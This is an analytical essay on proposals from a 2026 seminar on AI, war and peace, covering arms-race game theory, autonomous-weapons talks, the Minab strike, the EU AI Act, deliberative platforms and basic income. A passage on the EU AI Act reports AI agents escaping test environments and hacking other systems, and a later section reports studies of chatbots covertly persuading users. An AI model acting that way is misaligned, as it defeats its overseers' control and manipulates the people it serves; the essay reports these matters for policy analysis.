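Enforcement lowers the expected payoff from racing. Suppose the payoffs in the table are amounts rather than ranks, and that inspectors catch a racing state with probability p, in which case it incurs a penalty F. Racing then brings an expected 4 − pF against a state that holds back and 2 − pF against one that races, while restraint still brings 3 and 1. Restraint is the better choice in both cases if pF is greater than 1. Without inspection, p is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter racing. If inspectors catch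 one racing state in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, the highest payoff in the table.

It is hard to see who would collect F from a great power. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them. States can still punish each other by ending their own restraint. Suppose that A and B face the same choice every year, and that each will race permanently once it sees the other doing so. A state that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, compared with 3 every year if both keep their restraint. Restraint is worthwhile for a state that values next year's result at least half as much as this year's. If cheating takes two years to discover, that threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Fast detection can therefore partly replace an outside enforcer.

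This reasoning fails if a short lead could settle the contest, because the loser would have no later chance to retaliate. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, argues that small advantages in speed and lethality compound, so the gap between states that can build autonomous weapons and those that can't keeps widening. If so, governments have more reason to fear losing a single year than this calculation allows.

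The numbers are also open to dispute. Someone who thinks the winner of the race would probably lose control of its own AI might lower the 4 to 2. Each state would then do better to hold back if the other did, so good evidence that the other had stopped would be enough reason to stop too. The seminar's organisers treated talk of human extinction as an extreme, but if both sides feared it, they would find it much easier to agree on a halt.

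### "Fraternity in the age of AI"

In September 2025, a month before the seminar, another group made a more detailed request in *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Leo XIV and world leaders. Its members call the group an independent roundtable of experts, technology leaders and scholars, so the appeal, like the academy's report, is advice to the pope and not a Vatican statement.

The roundtable wants a binding international treaty with red lines, and an independent oversight institution with enforcement powers. In the table's terms, such an institution could raise both p and F. The red lines are stricter than anything on record from the seminar, whose speakers asked that humans keep final authority. The roundtable would bar AI from making life-or-death decisions, whether in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts. It would also forbid developing superintelligence until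 there is clear public consent and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is close to the condition in the Joint Statement signed that October.

Some of these proposals need narrower drafting before a government could sign them. A ship's automatic gun has a few seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a system that adjusts a patient's ventilator overnight can't wake a doctor for every change. Both arguably make life-or-death decisions, but few people would want to ban either.

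The roundtable opposes an "irresponsible race" towards ever more powerful AI but does not explain what a responsible race would be. It also does not say which states would have to join before the treaty took effect, or what the institution could do to a state that turned its inspectors away. A short appeal can reasonably leave these details to diplomats, but the details largely determine whether a state would benefit from breaking the treaty.

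### From attack to defence

O'Connell, the international lawyer, argued at the seminar for "adapting AI from offensive military uses to defense." The only public record of her argument is the sentence that phrase comes from, in which she told Notre Dame Law School that her case had found "new receptivity" at the seminar. Her earlier essay *Banning Autonomous Weapons* sets out the legal ideas that probably lie behind it.

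In the essay, O'Connell argues that security depends on respect for law. She rejects the realist view that a state is safe when its army has the latest weapons, and that it should reinterpret any law that gets in the way. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Even then, the state must aim only at the attacker, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. If she is right, a law-abiding government loses no lawful option by giving up weapons that are useful only for starting wars.

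The idea also has a strategic argument in its favour. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states have less to fear from each other's arms when defence is easier than attack and when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If one state's AI can only stop missiles, a rival can let it improve that AI without being left exposed. Both conditions have to hold for AI, and the main difficulty is telling defensive systems from offensive ones.

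Defensive systems, including landmines, are already the most common autonomous weapons, according to *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025). A weapon can serve a defensive purpose and still endanger civilians. A mine stays where a soldier buried it, but it can't distinguish a soldier from a child collecting firewood, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines for that reason.

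Ukraine's use of AI with autonomous weapons is a harder case. The Council on Foreign Relations cites it as legitimate defence against Russian aggression. But a drone that destroys a Russian supply convoy in occupied Ukraine could destroy a convoy anywhere, and self-defence under the UN Charter includes counterattack. The drone's use is defensive because of the reason for the war, which an inspector can't determine from the drone's software.

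Defensive weapons can also be threatening, because a state that could stop most of its rival's missiles might feel safe enough to strike first. For that reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. AI adds a further problem, because a government with software that predicts attacks is tempted to hit the supposed attacker early and call it defence. In his encyclical, the pope warns of defence turning into "threat prediction", as War on the Rocks notes. O'Connell had already criticised the United States for stretching the right of self-defence to cover potential future threats.

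A treaty could instead set limits based on what a weapon targets and where it operates. It could permit an autonomous system that guards a fixed site or a ship and fires only at incoming missiles, shells and drones, and prohibit one that roams in search of people. Such a rule would leave much of offensive warfare unregulated, but soldiers and inspectors could at least understand it.

O'Connell's essay goes further and argues for a complete ban on weapons that choose their own targets after launch. The American government has claimed that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties. She replies that careful targeting is irrelevant if there was no right to use force in the first place. She also argues that nobody can predict what a learning system will do, so one sent after members of the Islamic State might "learn" to attack protesters in Iran. That objection is strongest against weapons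 that keep learning after launch. An army could avoid it by freezing the software beforehand, although a frozen system can still behave unexpectedly in a new setting.

She also argues that, however well the technology works, a person should be present at the decision to kill out of respect for the victim's dignity, because a machine can only mimic compassion. She endorses four conditions for human control from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, which require much more than having somebody press a button. The operator must understand the full context of the particular attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, be able to call it off, and have time to think about whether the attack matters enough.

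### The talks in Geneva

Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons for a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, they set up an expert group in 2016 and endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons. The group was supposed to reach consensus on a draft of a possible legal instrument by 2026.

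That year's review conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session. More than 100 states had pushed for new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiators to finish a binding treaty within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

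The Guardian, as cited by Bot Mutiny, attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while the headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. American opposition would be consistent with declared US policy. The 2025 National Security Strategy promises that America will dominate autonomous weapons, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a plan to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

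Under the consensus rule, any one of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement, so the states with most to gain from an AI arms race can veto rules against it. The Holy See, which has taken part in these debates for years, told the UN Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that the weaponisation of AI had helped bring humanity to "a critical juncture". According to The Crux, it also described in stark terms how far governments have sidelined the institutions they built after the Second World War to prevent catastrophe.

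Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere. In 2025 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, opened its own discussions on autonomous weapons in New York, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Willing states have left a blocked forum before, to negotiate the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. These three countries accounted for just over half of the world's military spending in 2025, according to the ICRC post, so an autonomous weapons treaty without them would not cover most of the arms race. It could still make such weapons disreputable and harder to sell.

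Recorded drone attacks rose from 364 in 2018 to over 42,000 in 2025, according to Global Peace Index figures cited in Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace*. People still fly many of these drones, and the war in Ukraine accounts for much of the rise. But electronic jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, which gives both armies a practical reason to let drones finish attacks by themselves.

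### Washington and Beijing

Since the United States and China lead in AI, an agreement between them would do more than a treaty among a hundred smaller states. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

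Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment.

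This promise is unverified, so it doesn't change either government's incentives. Without a written text, the two governments can't even check that they promised the same thing. "Involved" might mean that an officer approves every strike or that a general approved the system last year.

The incident channel may prove more useful, although it sets no limits. If an American AI system malfunctions near a Chinese ship, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating the accident as an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for a similar reason in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years later.

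### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has tested how effective human involvement is. The American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so each may have had much longer per target, but the pace was still fast for checking what a building is used for.

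One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

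These explanations can all be partly true. Old intelligence could have led planners to the school without any AI, and a slower campaign might have given someone time to act on the warnings. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed, so Minab is weak evidence that AI chose a school as a target.

It is better evidence about the rules. A treaty on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't have applied, because Maven advises people and doesn't fire anything. SIPRI notes that policymakers have paid more attention to such "decision support systems" since their reported use in Gaza and Ukraine. A rule that a human must make the final decision would have applied, and if Amodei is right, the military complied with it. Sharkey's conditions would have been stricter. Among other things, the officers would have had to understand the context of each attack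 and have time to consider it.

The dispute also shows how hard enforcement would be. The army that carried out the strike holds most of the evidence, and even the company whose model may have been involved couldn't find out what happened.

### Binding rules in the European Union

Binding rules on AI do exist for companies. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Losing access to the European market would usually cost more, so it is probably the stronger threat.

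The EU's AI Act may soon face its first large test. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has less power over a model during testing, when its developers know least about it, than once it is on sale.

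The EU AI Act shows that 27 states can agree on common AI rules and give one body the power to enforce them, which is much of what the seminar wanted. But the EU already had a parliament, a court and a single market that companies badly want to sell in, and the world has none of these. EU governments also accepted strict rules for their companies while exempting AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

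### When one company slows down

Companies can slow AI development without rules requiring it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model does what its developers intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

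The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most about 7% of the delay. The estimate depends on the assumptions in the group's model of AI progress, but one would expect a small effect when a single company waits and its competitors continue.

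Anthropic may gain more from the delay than those days, because it can use the time to make its models harder to steal and its next one safer. The delay is also useful evidence that a leading developer can postpone a training run when it wants to. But it does little to slow the race, which supports the seminar's view that restraint has to cover everyone.

### Rivals, inspectors and large firms

Opponents of restraint worry most that a democracy that obeys a treaty might fall behind a dictatorship that signs it and cheats, leaving the less careful developer in the lead. Recent history gives them some support. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had complied with the treaty against anti-personnel mines, but they decided to leave it when Russia, which had never joined and still had such mines, looked dangerous after invading Ukraine.

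Supporters can answer that this is an argument against one-sided restraint, which few of them want. A treaty can specify that it takes effect only after named rivals join, so no state has to restrain itself first. But any one of those states can then block the treaty for the rest. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

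Robert Latiff, a retired American air force general who teaches the ethics of technology at Notre Dame, told Catholic News Service that a treaty is useful only if someone can verify it, and that verifying one on the use of AI in a system would be almost impossible. This problem weakens the comparison with nuclear disarmament that Pope Leo XIV (2026) drew when he presented his encyclical and said that AI "needs to be disarmed". Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval and one that doesn't may be identical except for a software setting, which a soldier could change after inspectors leave.

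Limits on training the most powerful AI models would probably be easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons, even though diplomats have spent ten years on the weapons. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, all of which is hard to hide. Under a global framework, inspectors could count the chips and check how their owners use them, although this would work less well if developers learned to get the same results with less computing power.

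Some rules have also lasted without inspectors. In 1995 the parties to the same Geneva convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has mostly held. This is probably partly because armies had other ways to disable an enemy and so lost little by agreeing, whereas they expect autonomous weapons to be much more useful.

Critics of a ban have long argued that existing law is enough. Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, written when campaigners first called for a ban on "killer robots", summarises a paper arguing that a ban won't work and that the laws of war can govern such weapons. Those laws already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But they depend on investigators finding out who decided what, and Minab suggests that this becomes harder as software takes over more of the work. New rules could at least require armies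 to record what a system recommended, who approved it and how long they took.

Another objection is that strict rules may protect the biggest developers from competition, because large firms can afford lawyers, audits and safety teams and start-ups often can't. The seminar's participants wanted the support of big technology companies, which makes this more likely, since firms that help to write rules tend to favour ones they can already meet. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by tying the heaviest duties to the scale of a model, as the EU does with extra obligations for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A university spin-off would then avoid most of the paperwork. Some risk would remain, but the industry wouldn't be competitive without rules either, because few companies can afford the chips.

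A single framework for every use of AI therefore looks out of reach for now, and narrower agreements have a better chance where cheating brings little gain. Control of nuclear weapons is the best example. A commission of experts recommended in September 2025 that states bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to CIGI. In July 2026 more than 200 participants at a meeting of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, affirmed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Compliance with such a ban would be hard to verify, but no government wants its own software to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has a reason to comply whatever its rivals do. Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the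 decision to use nuclear weapons, and that time the White House put it in writing.

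## AI in public deliberation and peacebuilding

The seminar discussed AI both as a weapon and as a means of making peace. The peacebuilding scholar Lisa Schirch made the most hopeful case. She told Notre Dame Law School that AI could "revitalize democracy" by letting very large numbers of people deliberate together about questions such as immigration and the climate. She also warned that it could seriously undermine democracy.

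Opinion polls only let people answer the pollster's questions. Schirch told Turner that deliberative platforms let the public "frame the conversation", because people can suggest their own ideas and listen to other people's. She had worked on such tools before the seminar, and her *Deliberative Technology* (2024) reported on a workshop where 45 peacebuilders examined them. In *Religion and AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), she traced her use of AI for peacebuilding to the ethics of the Anabaptists, a Protestant tradition with a long history of pacifism, so her case doesn't depend on Catholic teaching.

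### How a deliberative platform works

Suppose a town asks 100 residents what to do about traffic on its main shopping street. Residents write short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike. Here it finds three groups, which turn out to be mostly drivers, cyclists and shopkeepers. The table gives the share of each group that agrees with four of the statements.

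| Statement | Drivers (60) | Cyclists (25) | Shopkeepers (15) | Everyone | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the street open to cars all week | 90% | 8% | 80% | 68% | 8% |
| Close the street to cars | 25% | 96% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| Close it at weekends, but allow early deliveries | 65% | 72% | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| The street should work for everyone | 95% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 95% |

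On a simple count, keeping the street open beats closing it at weekends by 68% to 66%. But only two of the 25 cyclists want it open all week. Many platforms therefore look for "bridging" statements, which win support across groups. One way is to score each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. The weekend closure then gets 60% and the open street gets 8%. Group size doesn't affect the score, so the drivers can't win by outnumbering everyone else.

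A language model can then draft a summary of the statements that scored well. The residents need to vote on the draft too, because the model might leave out the early deliveries, which could be the only reason the shopkeepers agreed.

The fourth statement has the best score by either method but gives the council no information. Bridging favours vague statements because the easiest way to please every group is to leave out whatever they disagree about. Organisers can remove such statements, but then somebody has to decide which ones are too vague.

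### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Schirch's example was the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 170 Israeli and Palestinian civil society organisations. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* describes a project that uses software from the company Remesh. Participants write in their own language and vote on each other's statements, while algorithms search for shared values and divisions.

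The first dialogues took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, with about 138 peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first met separately, and each group listed its values and "red lines". About 120 people then joined a shared session in Hebrew, Arabic and English. A language model condensed their statements in a few hours, which can take negotiators months. Native speakers corrected the wording, and the participants voted on the final list without AI.

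At least 90% of participants on every side supported each of five demands to world leaders. They ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. They also agreed on some specific statements, including a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, which at least 84% of each side supported.

This is a remarkable level of agreement for wartime, but the participants were all peacebuilders who had volunteered, and there was no comparison group. The dialogues are good evidence that people who already want peace can quickly find words they share, but weak evidence that the method would work between hostile publics.

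One of the most useful steps also came from people talking to each other. Israeli participants had made justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 a red line. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some worried that this would forbid explaining why the attack happened. The group agreed to distinguish explaining an attack from calling it morally right, and later sessions used this distinction.

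The project has since grown: ALLMEP consulted about 500 civil society leaders in June 2025 and now surveys representative samples of the Israeli and Palestinian publics. In its entry for the Paris Peace Forum, the alliance claims that the findings informed the work of its member organisations and advocacy in the United States and Europe. This claim is about who received the findings, and doesn't establish whether the findings changed anyone's decisions.

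### The Habermas Machine

The best controlled evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

Five people each write a paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and software counts these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants, who never speak to each other, then rank the most successful drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to produce a revised set of drafts.

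The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, the researchers compared the AI with a human mediator. They picked this mediator at random from the group, provided training and promised a bonus for good statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, but the AI produced its statements in seconds, while the humans took several minutes.

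The effect on division is more relevant to peace. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average across the main experiments. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person switching sides in one of every five groups.

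Groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge at all, which suggests that mediation caused the convergence in the other groups. But opinions converged to a similar extent in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from any competent mediator, in which case AI's main contribution is to make mediators cheap.

A system that seeks agreement might reach it by ignoring minorities. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

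The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts before they deliberate, but this one didn't. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either, so a group using it could agree on something false.

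### From five people to a thousand

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to achieve equality, mass participation and careful discussion together. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote without requiring careful thought, while a citizens' assembly gives its members time to think but includes few people. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI could ease this conflict because a model can read far more opinions than a human mediator can.

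One proposal would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check their own table's statement and follow what happened to it afterwards.

The proposal still needs testing, and it could treat scattered minorities badly. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 residents use wheelchairs and the software seats one at each table. If every table's statement leaves out that one person's concern, the concern never reaches the clusters, even though a simple count would have shown that a tenth of the town shared it.

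Tessler and colleagues acknowledge other problems. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, so the simulated election would misrecord their votes. Large groups might also get short, bland statements, and people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included one nobody had expressed.

Participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can deliberate. *Habermolt* (2026) responds by letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time but give up much of the benefit of deliberating. A driver who reads a cyclist's reasons may come to accept a weekend closure. If the driver's AI representative does the reading, the driver may learn about the compromise only when the street closes. By Labrecque's test, the software would then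 replace a valuable human act.

Other critics object to the goal itself, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their objections. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion structured to reach it. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of training data, target and voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

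The Habermas Machine's developers reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This answer is reasonable for a platform designed to map opinion, but less so for a system trained to maximise endorsement, because an honest description of a bitter dispute may please nobody.

A further objection, from *Computation and Deliberation* in Communications of the ACM, is that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Private mediation does little to strengthen them. This may matter little when a town is choosing delivery hours, but former enemies who have to carry out a peace agreement also need some trust in each other.

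### Weighing trade-offs

Schirch also told Turner that AI could help negotiators at meetings such as COP30, the United Nations climate conference of November 2025, where the many trade-offs and large amounts of data make "a mathematical assistant" useful. A delegate could change one term of a draft agreement, such as the date for closing coal plants, and see the estimated effect on each country's costs and emissions.

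Such a tool can't determine how much a poor country's growth should count against a rich country's costs. People have to supply those weights. Tessler and colleagues give an example from American medicine. In the early 2000s, patients and doctors objected to the way the country allocated kidneys for transplant. It took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to produce a new algorithm, which weighs ten variables and was praised by both doctors and patient groups. AI might have summarised the consultations much faster, but people would still have had to argue about whether a younger patient should come first.

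Negotiators also have to trust the assistant. If one delegation supplies the software, the others will distrust its assumptions, so all sides would need to inspect the model and run it themselves.

### How well chatbots change political opinions

The ability to find words that people will endorse is also useful for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 19 language models persuaded people on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 participants. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods had a larger effect on persuasiveness than a model's size or its use of personal information. They also made the models' claims less accurate.

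Persuasion can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots spend about seven minutes urging British adults to sign a real petition. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. The chatbots mainly mobilised people who already sympathised with the cause. However, signing a petition is easy, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

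Outside paid surveys, people seldom have such conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that these effects amounted to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no vote.

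The hidden campaign failed largely because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned it.

This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots but much less so about deliberative platforms, which bring people together to discuss politics. In another test, closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of about 0.1 remained three weeks later. The Habermas Machine experiments found no sign that slanted statements shifted people's views, but any slant there was accidental. Nobody has shown that a platform would be safe if its operator wanted a particular result.

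### Who controls the platform

An operator could manipulate people without saying anything false, most simply by choosing the questions. This would injure people's dignity even if they liked the result. For example, a council that wants to close a shopping street could ask residents which days they prefer for the closure, without asking whether they want one, and then announce that drivers, cyclists and shopkeepers all agreed on Saturdays. ALLMEP's organisers reduced this risk in the joint dialogue by having representatives of each side review the questions before anyone answered them.

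The choice of groups can matter just as much. Suppose that 70% of drivers, 80% of cyclists and no shopkeepers support a charge on delivery vans. With three groups, the charge scores zero. If the operator tells the software to find only two groups and it combines the shopkeepers with the drivers, 42 of the 75 people in the combined group support the charge, and its score rises to 56% even though nobody has changed their mind. Operators should therefore publish anonymized votes so that outsiders can repeat the calculation with different groups.

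Full publication can be dangerous, though, because a deliberative platform collects people's political opinions in their own words. ALLMEP's organisers let people take part anonymously and didn't publish separate figures for each side, since someone could have used them to stir up division. In a calmer setting, a political party with access to the data could identify sympathetic residents and use chatbots to mobilise them. The petition experiments found the strongest effects for this use.

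A platform can also mislead people about how much influence they have. If a council collects residents' opinions for a year and then does what it had always planned, the residents have given it the appearance of consent and got nothing in return. Ireland's government promised to respond to each recommendation of the Citizens' Assembly set up in 2016, and the assembly's work led to the 2018 referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion. No government had to answer the letter from the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Requiring governments to reply publicly seems better than requiring them to obey, because the people who take part online are self-selected and unelected.

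Schirch told Turner that she wants technology platforms to have ethics ratings, like those consumers already have for food and car safety. She is worried about environmental damage, exploitative labour and AI models trained on biased data. A crash test measures one kind of harm by an agreed method, but these ratings would have to cover several. A platform could use little electricity and still rely on badly paid workers, so separate ratings would be more informative than one overall grade. The raters would also need information that companies often keep private, so the scheme would probably require a disclosure law.

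Ratings would help councils more than residents, because residents can't choose which platform their town uses. A council could refuse to buy a platform that scored badly on whether participants can propose questions, whether outsiders can recount the votes, and who keeps the data.

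## Work and the sharing of AI's gains

The seminar's participants called their economic programme "technological social justice". They wanted workers, employers, scientists and governments to cooperate on how AI enters the workplace, and technological progress to be treated as a global public good. To share the wealth that AI creates, they proposed an unconditional universal basic income and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in income-producing assets.

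In Fundación Pablo VI's *Es fundamental un juramento hipocrático para los ingenieros y los programadores*, Béliz, who helped to organise the seminar, describes the cooperation as a four-way dialogue between states, companies, workers and universities. He adds universities to the governments, employers and unions that the International Labour Organization has brought together since 1919. Researchers can sometimes tell a union what a system will do before it reaches the workplace. But an employer can listen and then install the system anyway, unless the law gives workers some power. In Germany, elected works councils have to agree before an employer brings in software that monitors staff, which gives the employer a reason to negotiate.

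Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone out. A published method for training AI is a public good, since a university in Nairobi can use it without taking it away from one in Boston. The computers that run the finished model are not, because their capacity is limited. ITIF's *The Pope’s AI Encyclical Marks the Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, warns that without intellectual property there would be fewer new drugs and less new software. That is a fair objection to abolishing patents, but it doesn't apply to research that governments pay for in advance and then publish, as they did with the human genome.

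### What AI has done to jobs so far

The case for new payments depends largely on AI affecting people's earnings. *Universal Basic Capital*, by Berggruen and Gardels, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI may affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. These jobs could change without disappearing. In roughly half of them, AI may make workers more productive, and in the other half it may take over key tasks, which could reduce hiring and pay.

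Earlier waves of automation mostly spared educated workers. Brookings' *The unexpected visionary* describes a reversal, with generative AI most affecting law, business, finance and creative work. It also points to a threat to clerical jobs, which have long given stable employment to women without a degree, and to call centres in India and the Philippines. At the time of writing, though, AI was mostly helping people with their work rather than replacing them.

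AI's measured effects on work were still small on average in 2025. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by at most 1 or 2%. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen.

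Both results can be true, because a company can stop hiring junior workers long before it dismisses anyone, and junior workers are a small part of the workforce. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain some of the fall, although the Stanford researchers tried to rule out causes that affected whole firms. AI has also improved a great deal since, so neither study is a good basis for predicting the next ten years.

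MacKenzie's *New Research Provides Roadmap for AI Workforce Policy* presents a joint report by Notre Dame and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that responds to the research on young workers. The report recommends training, better data, stronger safety nets, and help for particular places and industries. Better data would be especially useful because unemployment statistics don't record why a law firm hired three graduates this year instead of ten.

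### Two ways to pay $500 a month

Paying $500 a month to every adult in a country with 100 million adults would cost $6,000 per adult and $600 billion in total each year.

With a basic income, the government raises money in taxes and pays it out directly. If wages average $60,000 across all adults, a 10% tax on wages would fund a payment of $6,000 to each adult. A cleaner on $20,000 pays $2,000 in tax, receives $6,000 and gains $4,000. Someone on $60,000 breaks even, and a lawyer on $150,000 loses $9,000. Much of the $600 billion goes back to the people who paid it, so the net transfer is smaller than the total, but the tax is still large for a payment that few people could live on.

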